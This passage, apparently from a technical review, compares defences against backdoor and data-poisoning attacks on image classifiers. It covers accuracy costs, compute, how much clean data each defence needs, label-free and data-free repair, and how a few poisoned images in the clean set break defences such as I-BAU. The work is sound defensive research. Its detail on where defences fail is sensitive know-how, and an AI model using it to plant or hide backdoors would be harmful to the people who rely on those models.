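| Twins | Accuracy before defence | Loss, fine-tuning | Loss, fine-pruning | Loss, Neural Attention Distillation |
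|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, rate never falls (as published) | 91.50 | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
| WaNet, rate falls | 94.18 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| BadNets, rate falls (as published) | 93.71 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| BadNets, rate never falls | 91.09 | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

The accuracy gains depended on the training schedule, not on the attack. Fine-tuning brought all four groups to about 93.5%, so models that started below that level gained accuracy and models that started above it lost some. Fine-tuning did more than complete the missing part of the schedule, because about three quarters of the gain in a badly trained WaNet twin came in the first five passes, before the learning rate had fallen noticeably.

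BackdoorBench's rating hides the problem because it counts any gain in accuracy as a loss of zero. Comparisons between defences on a single attack are mostly reliable, since every defence starts from the same poisoned model. Averages over several attacks are unreliable, as are claims that a defence improves on having no defence.

Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that cite the benchmark and propose a defence. They found that two papers' claims of no accuracy loss depended on the badly trained models. They reran both defences, TSBD and CGD, on twin WaNet models. When the models were trained with the published schedule, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points and CGD by 2.43. When they were trained with a falling learning rate, TSBD lowered accuracy by 2.59 points and CGD by 0.41.

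Fine-tuning improves the accuracy of a badly trained model, but it could do the same if the model had no backdoor. Heavy poisoning can also leave a model with low accuracy that fine-tuning improves. At a poisoning rate of 10%, SIG's striped trigger reduced a model's accuracy to 84.58%, and fine-tuning raised it by 6.16 points. The corresponding twins started at 93.83% and lost 0.07 points after fine-tuning.

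### A low cost can mean that little happened

The accuracy loss also depends on the size of the clean set. Xu and colleagues tested two defences with different amounts of clean data on ResNet-18 models poisoned with a BadNets backdoor and on their unpoisoned twins, repeating each test up to ten times. The backdoor counts as removed here if the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less.

| Clean data | Twin's loss, fine-pruning | Backdoors removed | Twin's loss, fine-tuning | Backdoors removed |
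|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% (2,500) | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% (5,000) | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% (10,000) | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% (50,000) | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning deletes the same share of neurons in every row, but the model can relearn more of what it lost when it has more clean images. The last row is only a reference point, since a defender with 50,000 clean images could train on those instead. The original papers for the defences the team checked reported accuracy losses of 0.2 to 3.6 points, except for one that reported a gain. Changing only the amount of clean data can produce almost that whole range, so losses from papers that used different amounts aren't comparable.

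Fine-tuning appears to use the least compute and lose the least accuracy with 500 clean images, but with that few it removed no backdoors. The number of passes was fixed, so a small clean set meant few updates to the weights, which left both accuracy and the backdoor almost unchanged.

The same caution applies to the low losses in the BadNets experiment. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation always removed the BadNets backdoor, but they succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs against four other attacks (Blended, Low Frequency, Refool and FTrojanNN, which hides its trigger in an image's frequencies). Against Blended, the average ASR was 87.5% after fine-tuning, 67.6% after Neural Attention Distillation and 13.0% after fine-pruning. Li and colleagues got a much lower figure for Neural Attention Distillation by tuning it for each attack, whereas these runs used BackdoorBench's fixed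 settings.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning did much better on the same four attacks, removing the backdoor in 21 of 23 runs. With a threshold chosen without using attack success rate (ASR), it lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.2 to 6.2 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation. Part of that loss comes from the threshold rule, which prunes as much as it can while keeping accuracy within 10% of the original. A stricter limit reduces the loss but may remove few backdoors. With a two-point limit, the team's own implementation removed only 3 of 14 BadNets backdoors.

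### Compute for clean-set defences

Compute is harder to compare because papers almost never report running time, memory use or the amount of computation, as Abad and colleagues found in their survey. The best available figures come from the logs of the *TARE* experiments. This section supplements them with counts of the work each method has to do.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained 15 twin models on CIFAR-10 and ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation on each. The 60 runs took 5.9 GPU-hours, or about 24 minutes on average for each model and its three repairs.

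Training took most of that time. Ordinary training makes 100 passes over 50,000 images, or 5 million image computations. Fine-tuning with the benchmark's settings makes 100 passes over 2,500 images, or 250,000 computations, a twentieth as many. If time is proportional to this count, training took about 20 minutes and each repair about one. The repairs probably took somewhat longer than this, since Neural Attention Distillation, for example, also has to run the teacher model.

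Defences that search for triggers or dangerous neurons need more compute, but still not much on a dataset of this size. A later batch of at least 146 runs on already trained models took 27.1 GPU-hours, an average of no more than about 11 minutes each. Most of these runs used Neural Cleanse, Adversarial Neuron Pruning or Anti-Backdoor Learning, which trains a new model from scratch.

Neural Cleanse needs more compute as the number of classes grows, because it searches for a trigger for each one. The team's implementation took 300 optimisation steps per class, or 3,000 for CIFAR-10. The same settings would require 300,000 steps for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, on a larger network and with larger images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning took 2,000 steps to learn its masks, a number that doesn't depend on how many classes there are.

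### Compute for training on poisoned data

A defence that uses only the poisoned training set has to train the model, so it takes at least about as long as ordinary training. Anti-Backdoor Learning is fairly close to that minimum. Huang and colleagues' Decoupling-Based Defence takes considerably longer because it has two long stages, one self-supervised and one semi-supervised. The classifier stage between them is short by comparison.

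The self-supervised stage is also slower per pass, because SimCLR processes two altered copies of every image. If both long stages made 100 passes over CIFAR-10, the first would need 10 million image computations and the last at least 5 million. With the same number of passes, the total is at least three times that of ordinary training and sixty times that of fine-tuning on 2,500 images. The real ratios are likely to be higher, because self-supervised learning often needs more passes than ordinary training to reach good accuracy.

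Xu and colleagues tried D-ST, a defence that trains a new model and learns features partly by comparing altered copies of images. They dropped it because it took too much compute, stopping after about 128 of the 200 planned passes through the training data. Those passes had taken 2.1 GPU-hours, or about a minute each, which is at least four times as long as a pass of ordinary training. All 200 would have taken more than three hours for a single model.

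DP-SGD needs more compute than ordinary training because it must measure the length of each image's gradient before clipping it. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which a graphics processor can compute for all the images together. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one gradient takes up about 44 megabytes at the usual four bytes per number, and storing one for each of 128 images takes 5.6 gigabytes. The defender can save memory by processing fewer images at a time, but training then takes longer. Training only the last layers of a pretrained network, as Razmi and colleagues did, avoids most of the extra work because far fewer weights need a gradient. It also limits the loss of accuracy, which is otherwise DP-SGD's main drawback.

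Tuning widens the gap in compute between the two kinds of defence. A defender can try six values of *β* in Neural Attention Distillation by repeating a short repair six times, but trying six noise levels in DP-SGD means training six models from scratch. The formal certificates based on DP-SGD need even more compute, since they can involve several hundred models.

ShrinkPad needs no training, but it adds 3 to 5 milliseconds to every prediction. For a service that classifies a million images a day, that adds up to 50 to 83 minutes of processing time daily. Within a day or two, the total exceeds the time needed to train a CIFAR-10 model, although a large service could spread the work over many machines.

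A firm with a scraped dataset has to train a model whichever defence it chooses. Training normally and then repairing the model with clean images takes about 5% more computation than training alone. Decoupling-Based Defence takes at least three times as much as training alone under the assumptions above, but the firm doesn't have to collect or check any images. For CIFAR-10, the extra computation takes about an hour on one processor, which is probably cheaper than paying someone to verify 2,500 images. For a model that takes weeks to train on many processors, verifying the images would cost far less than the extra computation. A user who has downloaded a finished model saves even more computation with a clean-set defence, because the publisher has already trained the model.

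## How much clean data is enough, and where can it come from?

Repairing a finished model takes little computation but requires clean images, and published defences differ a hundredfold in how many they assume. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists 100 images for a detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies, 1,000 for Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, and 20% of the training set for De-Pois, which checks training examples for poison. Neural Attention Distillation assumes 5%. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) gives every defence it tests 1% by default.

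The table gives these sizes as numbers of images. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The last column shows how many ImageNet-1K images are needed to match the number of examples per class in CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Assumed size | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-1K, same number per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | 100 images | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
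| Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | 1,000 images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Defences in the 2024 tests | 1% | 500 | 12,800 | 50,000 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 5% | 2,500 | 64,000 | 250,000 |
| De-Pois | 20% | 10,000 | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |

A clean set of 100 images leaves at least 900 ImageNet-1K classes without an example. A clean set sized as a percentage of the training data grows with the dataset, but 5% provides 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 and only 64 on ImageNet-1K.

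These sizes are conventions, and few papers show that they are the minimum needed. Zeng and colleagues, for example, gave I-BAU 5,000 images in their own CIFAR-10 tests. De-Pois, however, has been tested with less clean data, and its accuracy at detecting poison drops from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the clean share falls towards 0.5% of the training set, or 250 CIFAR-10 images.

### What happens as the clean set shrinks

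Li and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation and three other defences with between 1% and 20% of the training data, and averaged the results over their six attacks. With 1%, distillation left an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.93% and reduced accuracy by 4.69 points. With 5%, the ASR was 7.22% and accuracy fell by 2.66 points. With 20%, the ASR was almost zero.

The other defences benefited unevenly from more clean data. Mode connectivity repair, which looks for a better model on a path between two sets of weights, had an ASR of 25.59% with 5% clean data and almost zero with 20%. Fine-tuning also improved but was still about ten points worse than these two at 20%. Fine-pruning improved very little beyond 5%, because it had already deleted too many neurons for retraining to help.

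*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) compares six defences on CIFAR-10, using clean subsets of 1%, 5% and 10%. With 1%, several defences failed. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an attack success rate (ASR) of around 80% against Narcissus, and FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model while shrinking unusually large weights, left a similar ASR against BadNets. With 5%, accuracy stayed above 80% in all but one case, and with 10%, most ASRs were below 40%.

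Even a 5% clean set was too small for some defences against some attacks. Against the label-consistent attack, the ASR was 81.37% after FT-SAM and 44.86% after Neural Attention Distillation, but 4.57% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Huo and Wolter's own method kept the ASR below 9% against all six attacks with 5% clean data, and its lead over the other defences was largest at 1%. But it also needs control of training, because it trains two models on the poisoned data before they learn from each other on the clean set.

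The choice of method can matter more than the amount of data. *Pick your Poison* reports the ASR that remains after each of five defences when the defender stops before accuracy falls by more than two points. The table averages these results over six attacks, in per cent. Without a defence, the average ASR was about 77% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 1% | 2.5% | 5% | ImageNet, 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
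|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Tuning | 2 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 26 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 9 | 7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 48 | 46 | 43 | 33 | 33 | 27 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 71 | 55 | 50 | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Fine-pruning | 68 | 67 | 68 | 58 | 57 | 54 |

Pivotal Tuning, the paper's own method, did better with 500 CIFAR-10 images than any other method tested did with 2,500. It trains the model to classify the clean images correctly while keeping its weights close to their original values and pushing its internal features away from the original features. On ImageNet it needed 2.5% of the training set, or about 32,000 images, to reduce every attack's success rate to 5% or less.

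These are single runs, but the defender's tuning was realistic. For each dataset and amount of clean data, the defender planted a BadNets backdoor in a model of their own and chose the settings that removed it best. The strict accuracy limit probably explains why Neural Attention Distillation did much worse here than in its designers' tests, where it lost 2.66 points on average with the same 5%.

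### Why accuracy can go before the backdoor

Many settings of a ResNet-18's weights classify 50 images correctly, so fine-tuning on only those images doesn't ensure that the model stays accurate on others. Accuracy on other images can fall a lot while the backdoor survives, since clean images barely activate the backdoor's neurons.

*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects. This table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, for ISSBA, an attack that uses a different invisible trigger for each image. Before any defence, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 92.88% and an ASR of 97.07%.

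| Clean images | I-BAU | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Neural polarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 86.53 / 2.89 | 92.02 / 16.18 | 90.88 / 2.77 |
| 500 | 84.21 / 17.73 | 92.06 / 28.67 | 90.48 / 0.43 |
| 250 | 76.84 / 51.90 | 92.13 / 27.61 | 90.80 / 10.03 |
| 50 | 67.48 / 98.37 | 88.31 / 22.28 | 89.48 / 8.97 |

With 50 clean images, I-BAU lowered the model's accuracy by 25 points and left the backdoor fully working. I-BAU trains the model against an image change fitted to the clean images, and with only 50 of them, that change probably has little in common with the trigger. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) also notes that I-BAU works less well with fewer clean samples.

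The other two methods adjust far fewer parameters, so they have less capacity to overfit. Adversarial Neuron Pruning learns only its masks. Zhu and colleagues insert a single extra layer, the neural polarizer, into the model and keep all the original weights fixed. They train the layer to undo small changes that push an image towards the most probable wrong class, according to the model's output. Where they place it, the layer has roughly 260,000 weights, about a fortieth of the number in the whole network.

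### Repairs with ten or twenty images

*One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022) tests a defence that uses as little as one clean image per class, or ten in total on CIFAR-10. The defence reduces the weights linked to a trigger instead of deleting whole neurons. Across five attacks, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from almost 100% to between 8.66% and 10.68%. Accuracy fell by 10 to 18 points from about 88%. The paper calls this drop minimal because the alternatives did worse. Against BadNets, for example, I-BAU reduced accuracy to 60.18% and still left an ASR of 97.33%.

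A defender who also has the poisoned training set can use a few verified images to filter it. Han and colleagues use two clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and two images that an expert has confirmed are poisoned, 22 in all. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, converts every training image into features. The defender scores each image by its similarity to the 22 and removes those that resemble the poisoned pair more than the clean images.

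The method fits nothing to the 22 images, so it can't overfit them. With 1% of the training set poisoned, it cut the ASR of Narcissus from 91.20% to 13.10% and kept accuracy at 92.81%. Against three attacks that use familiar triggers but choose carefully which images to poison, the ASR was still 27% to 46%. Needing two confirmed poisons is also demanding, since a defender who has them already knows an attack took place.

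### Does the clean set need labels?

Labels are often the most expensive part of a clean set. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, do without them by letting the suspect model label the images itself. The defender:

1. copies the suspect model and replaces some of the copy's weights with random values, from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the deepest blocks;
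2. shows both models clean, unlabelled images;
3. trains the copy to give the same probabilities as the original.

In symbols, the copy minimises

> KL( *p*<sub>original</sub>(*x*) ‖ *p*<sub>copy</sub>(*x*) ), averaged over the unlabelled images *x*

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The random weights are essential. An exact copy would already match the original on every image, so training would change nothing. With the random weights, the copy has to relearn part of its behaviour, and it sees only images without a trigger.

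With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, this defence reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 97.18% to 3.74% and lowered accuracy by 1.15 points. With the same number of labelled images, Neural Attention Distillation reduced ASR only to 11.26%, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced it to 1.56% but lowered accuracy by 2.61 points. Labels therefore helped very little on these benchmarks.

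### Does it need to match the training data?

Pang and colleagues then repaired the same CIFAR-10 models with unlabelled images from other datasets. All figures except the numbers of images are percentages.

| Source of images | Number | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 91.59 | 3.74 | 9.86 (WaNet) |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 2,500 | 82.59 | 17.99 | 83.89 (WaNet) |
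| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 2,500 | 91.06 | 15.32 | 61.75 (Blended) |
| Larger ImageNet sample, 1,000 classes | 20,000 | 91.99 | 9.71 | 22.60 (WaNet) |

Using traffic-sign images lowered the model's accuracy by ten points, whereas using varied photographs lowered it by less than two. The larger sample did better than Tiny-ImageNet, but it had eight times as many images as well as more classes. In a separate test that used 2,000 images throughout, spreading them over more classes tended to lower the attack success rate (ASR) and barely changed accuracy, so variety helps even without more images.

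More images didn't always help: adding photographs from the two ImageNet collections raised the ASR for Blended, SIG and WaNet. Pang and colleagues suspect that some web images contain faint noise similar to these triggers. Such images would activate the backdoor during the repair, and the copy would learn it from the original. If so, collected images can undermine the repair even when nobody has deliberately poisoned them.

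The original model's full probabilities are more useful here than its top prediction alone. A traffic sign has no correct CIFAR-10 label, but the probabilities still contain information about how the model responds to shapes and colours. With Tiny-ImageNet, using only the top predictions lowered accuracy from 91.06% to 88.77%. Methods that train on labels, such as Neural Cleanse's retraining step, can't use images from unrelated classes in this way.

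### Can the defender generate the images?

If the suspect model is an image generator, it can produce its own clean set. *Elijah* (2023) repairs backdoored diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise and still produce ordinary images when the trigger is absent from their input. The ASR after the repair was the same whether the defender used real images equal to 10% of the training data or the same number of generated ones.

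A defender can make images from the classifier itself through model inversion, which adjusts an artificial image until the classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. But the trigger also makes a backdoored classifier confident, so an image built for the target class could end up containing something like the trigger. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* uses model inversion to supply I-BAU with images. It requires high confidence and also sets conditions on how stable the results are when the image or the model changes slightly.

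*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) also claims to work with a few images or none. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor and prunes only a few. The model therefore loses less accuracy, and restoring accuracy is the step that usually needs clean data.

### Pruning from the weights alone

The hobbyist who has downloaded a model and has no images at all can still examine its weights. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the fact that a small trigger changes the model's answer completely. Some channels in the network must therefore react strongly to small changes in the image. The Lipschitz constant of a function *g* is the smallest *L* for which

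> ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)‖ ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x′*‖ for all inputs *x* and *x′*

A channel with a large constant can change a great deal in response to a small change in the image. The exact constant is hard to compute, but multiplying together the largest stretch that each layer's weights can cause gives an upper limit. All channels in one layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare *σ*<sub>*k*</sub>, the largest stretch caused by channel *k*'s own weights. The method deletes a channel if

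> *σ*<sub>*k*</sub> > *μ* + *u* · *s*

where *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the layer. If the mean were 1.0, the standard deviation 0.2 and *u* = 3, the defender would delete every channel above 1.6.

To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel of a BadNets model changed when they added the trigger. The channels that changed most usually had unusually high limits. Pruning them lowered the average ASR over seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and reduced accuracy by only 0.67 points. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which used 500 clean images, left an average ASR of 18.23%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average ASR was 1.89% without data and 17.62% with 1,000 images. The data-free procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

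The weak point is the threshold *u*. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet. They generally recommend 3 to 4, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. If *u* is too low, the method deletes channels that the model needs, and a defender with no images can't measure the damage. The label-consistent attack left the narrowest range of workable values, since its channels stood out less.

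*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) criticises the method for ignoring data, which is important for revealing how a backdoor behaves. An attacker who trains the model could probably also keep the backdoor channels' weights within the normal range, but one who only poisons the data has less control over them.

### Missing classes

Most tests draw the clean set at random from all classes, so the evidence on missing classes is indirect. Small random samples miss some classes by chance. Ten random CIFAR-10 images have a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of missing any given class, so they miss about 3.5 of the ten classes on average. A random 1,000 images from ImageNet-1K would miss about 370 of its 1,000 classes. The one-shot tests avoided this by taking one image from each class.

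The closest experiment is by Han and colleagues, who compared sets of verified clean images that were balanced across classes with sets that were not. With balanced sets, their detector wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean training images. With unbalanced sets, it removed 1,500 to 2,200, and it needed about five confirmed poisoned images instead of two to find most of the other poisoned images. They conclude that how evenly the clean images are spread across classes matters more than how many there are.

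For a repair, the danger of leaving a class out of the clean data probably depends on the method. Fine-tuning on labelled images from nine classes rewards the model for never answering with the tenth. Copying the original model's probabilities has less of this effect, as the repairs with traffic signs show. They used no images from any CIFAR-10 class, yet accuracy was still 82.59%.

### What does a clean set cost?

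A defender can collect clean images directly, get them from a controlled source or pay experts to verify existing ones. Images the defender collects are the easiest to trust because no outsider handles them. *Pick your Poison* suggests using platforms that restrict who can post, which is cheaper but requires trusting the platform. A published list of web links is less trustworthy because an attacker can take over some of the linked sites. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million linked images, by buying expired web domains.

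Verification costs grow in proportion to the number of images, as Han and colleagues point out, because clean-label poison requires careful study of each one. Even then, inspectors can miss it. The cost of either route is roughly

> number of images × time per image × hourly cost

Suppose a firm that sells a few hundred products wants a classifier to recognise them. An employee could photograph one item every 30 seconds and would already know its label. A hospital may need two specialists to read each scan for five minutes. The hours of work below assume these illustrative times.

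| Clean images | Firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 500 | 4 | 83 |
| 2,500 | 21 | 417 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 1,667 |

At $150 an hour, 2,500 scans would cost the hospital about $62,500 and 500 scans about $12,500. The firm could photograph 2,500 items in three working days, although its pictures would have to resemble those that customers send. The firm can easily improve a repair by enlarging its clean set. The hospital has more reason to choose a method that works with 1% or less, or to look for existing labels, such as diagnoses that later tests confirmed.

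The hospital could also use unlabelled scans from its own machines, which would remove most of the specialists' work. Pang and colleagues tested this approach only on small photographs and traffic signs, so its accuracy on scans is uncertain. The hospital would still need some labelled scans to check the repaired model. If the model is right 90% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.2 percentage points with 50 test images, 1.3 with 500 and 0.6 with 2,500. So a repair that needs only 50 images may still need several hundred more to check whether it has damaged the model.

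## How clean must the clean set be, and can it be found inside the poisoned data?

Tests of clean-set defences nearly always use a clean set with no poison in it. Some defenders can't count on that because they have to pick their clean images out of the untrusted training set. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where guaranteeing clean examples would mean monitoring how contributors record and upload their clips. Even a defender who pays people to check images may end up with some contamination, meaning poisoned images in the supposedly clean set.

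### How much contamination breaks a defence

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, mixed bad images into the clean sets of five defences. They tested Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, the frequency-based detector and MNTD, which looks for backdoored models. The fifth, MW-Net, trains on data with wrong labels and uses its clean set to decide how much weight to give each training image.

| Defence | Size of clean set | Bad images in it | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
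|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector | 100 | 1 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 | 10 | Detection score (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) | 99.92 | 62.78 |
| I-BAU | 1,000 | 8 | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 30 | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net | 100 | 20 | Clean accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse repaired a traffic-sign classifier whose BadNets backdoor initially had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4%. Contaminating 0.8% of the clean set was enough to undo most of I-BAU's repair. One poisoned image in 100 left the frequency-based detector far worse than guessing, presumably because it learned to treat traces of the trigger as normal. MW-Net did much better, but its 20 bad images had only random wrong labels, with no trigger.

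A poisoned image undermines a repair because it pairs the trigger with the target label, which is the link the defender wants to remove from the model. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse weaken this link by training the model on correctly labelled images that carry a reconstructed trigger. According to Zeng and colleagues, I-BAU is more sensitive to poisoned images because it adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh them. The original recipe for Neural Cleanse adds the trigger to a fifth of the images, so a set of 1,000 would contain 200 corrected examples to counteract 30 poisoned ones. Their explanation presumably applies to how they ran I-BAU, since its formula adds the trigger to every image.

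The published results cover only one contamination level for each defence, so they don't show where each one starts to fail. For example, it is unknown whether one poisoned image in 1,000 would weaken I-BAU.

### The chance that a random sample is clean

A defender could simply draw images from the training set at random and hope that none of them is poisoned. If the poisoning rate is *r*, the chance that *n* random draws contain no poison is

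> (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the chance that 1,000 random draws are all clean is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. The table gives the chance for other sample sizes and poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | 50 images | 1,000 images | 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Narcissus) | 98% | 61% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
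| 5% | 8% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A random sample doesn't have to be clean if the defence tolerates a little contamination. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 images contains one poisoned image on average and almost never as many as the eight that broke I-BAU. At 1%, the chance of drawing eight or more is about 78%. Random sampling may therefore be good enough when the poisoning rate is low, but the defender doesn't know the rate and can't tell from the sample whether it is low.

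Repairs that work with very few images have an advantage here. The neural polarizer still removed most of a backdoor with 50 clean images, and if 0.1% of the training set is poisoned, 50 images drawn at random would probably all be clean. If one were poisoned, however, 2% of the sample would be contaminated, and nobody has shown that the method works at that level.

### Can people find the poisoned images?

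To test human inspection, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each one. A different group of three annotators inspected each set. The annotators saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and matched the label.

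Annotators missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average in the ten attacks that changed both the image and the label, and 8.3% when only the label was wrong. But they missed over 86% in the five attacks that changed only the image, which included the label-consistent attack and three versions of Narcissus. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The annotators also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

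Suppose a defender has 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and keeps only those that pass inspection. About 818 of the 900 clean images pass in either case.

| Attack changes | Poisoned images that pass | Contamination after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Image and label | 11 | 11 / 829 = 1.3% |
| Image only | 86 | 86 / 904 = 9.5% |

Inspection reduces contamination from 10% to 1.3% in the first row, which is still above the 0.8% at which I-BAU failed. In the second row it barely reduces contamination. The comparison with I-BAU is rough, because the annotators looked at CIFAR-10 photographs and the I-BAU test used traffic signs. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how much resolution affects people's judgement.

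Inspection works better when less of the data is poisoned. If annotators always made errors at these rates, one inspection would bring contamination below 0.8% whenever the attacker had changed both image and label in fewer than about 6% of the images. If a second annotator made mistakes independently of the first and the defender kept only images that both accepted, contamination would fall to about 0.16% in the first row but would still be about 9% in the second. Real annotators probably miss many of the same images, so the benefit would be smaller.

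### Typical images are not always clean

An automatic method for finding a clean set has an easier task than a poison detector, because it only has to find perhaps a thousand images that are almost certainly clean and can ignore the other clean images. Adaptively Splitting Defence and the coreset method of Zhao and Wressnegger also separate images treated as clean from the rest, but they need many more because they train a whole model on the images they keep.

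Zeng and colleagues adapted five existing ways of ranking images and used each to pick 100 images from every CIFAR-10 class. The Narcissus attack had poisoned 10% of the dog pictures, so a random choice of 100 dogs would have contained about ten poisoned ones. One method reconstructed a typical dog from the trained model and kept the pictures closest to it. All 100 of its choices were poisoned, because Narcissus makes images look more typical of their class.

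Another method kept the images with the highest loss early in training, relying on the finding behind Anti-Backdoor Learning that a model learns poisoned images unusually fast. When the attack relabelled cats as dogs, only 69% of the images it kept were clean, compared with 83% for a random choice. A mislabelled cat has no trigger to make it easy to learn, so its loss stays high and the method keeps it. Against Narcissus, keeping the images with the lowest Spectral Signatures scores did slightly better than chance, with 94% clean, but even 6% contamination is far too much for I-BAU.

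### How META-SIFT works

META-SIFT looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part predicts the labels of the other part as badly as possible. Suppose one part contains only clean images and the other contains the stamped trucks labelled "cat". A model trained on the clean part has learned what trucks look like and has never seen the trigger, so its loss on the stamped trucks is high. If some stamped trucks were in the first part, the model would learn the trigger and predict "cat" for the rest, which would lower the loss.

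In symbols, the defender chooses the part *B* to

> maximise Σ *L*( *θ*(*B*), *z* ) over all images *z* outside *B*

where *θ*(*B*) stands for the weights that minimise the loss on *B*. The part *B* must contain the same number of images from each class and at least half of the dataset.

Trying every possible split would take far too long, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one part. A small second network computes the weight from the image's loss. The defender:

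1. trains a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight equal to 1;
2. makes a second pass, and for each batch first adjusts the second network so that images with low weights have a high loss, and then updates the classifier using the new weights;
3. repeats the first two steps with different random seeds, which gives five pairs of networks in the main tests;
4. randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs every image, and has each pair compute weights for a different altered version;
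5. averages the weights for each image and keeps the images with the highest average in each class.

The random changes in the fourth step make the selection stricter, because an image must get a high weight in several versions. In a test with a 5% BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, META-SIFT could select 5,170 images before including a poisoned one, but only 280 without the changes. Using one pair of networks instead of five reduced the number to 1,550, while using ten increased it only to 5,330.

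The whole procedure took about eight minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with an hour and a half for training an ordinary model on the same hardware.

### How well defences work on the selected images

In the main tests, Zeng and colleagues had META-SIFT select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under twelve attacks, including BadNets, Blended, the label-consistent attack, Narcissus and the input-aware attack. The selected set contained no poison in any run. The same was true for traffic signs, face photographs and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, and for CIFAR-10 when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the target class or as much as 40% of it.

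The results at 1% poison are weaker evidence than those at 40%, because 100 images chosen at random from a class with 1% poison have a 37% chance of all being clean. At 40%, that chance is practically zero.

They then gave the selected images to defences that need a clean set. The table shows the range of ASRs after the defences repaired traffic-sign models with five different backdoors, using 1,000 images for each repair. Without a defence, the ASR was between 97% and 99%.

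| Source of the 1,000 images | ASR, Neural Cleanse | ASR, I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be clean | 16.3–19.2 | 5.3–18.8 |
| Random choice from the poisoned training set | 59.1–71.3 | 93.3–98.8 |
| META-SIFT | 15.0–17.6 | 4.5–10.7 |

I-BAU was ineffective when given a random choice of images from the poisoned data. With META-SIFT's selection, both defences did at least about as well as with images known to be clean, and usually slightly better. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the selected images are more consistent, which makes it easier to reconstruct the trigger accurately. In their comparison, triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from META-SIFT's images had an average loss of 0.277, against 0.332 with random clean images.

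The comparison covers attack success rate (ASR) but not clean accuracy. Images with a high weight in every altered version are probably easy to classify, so repairing a model with them could reduce its accuracy on unusual images.

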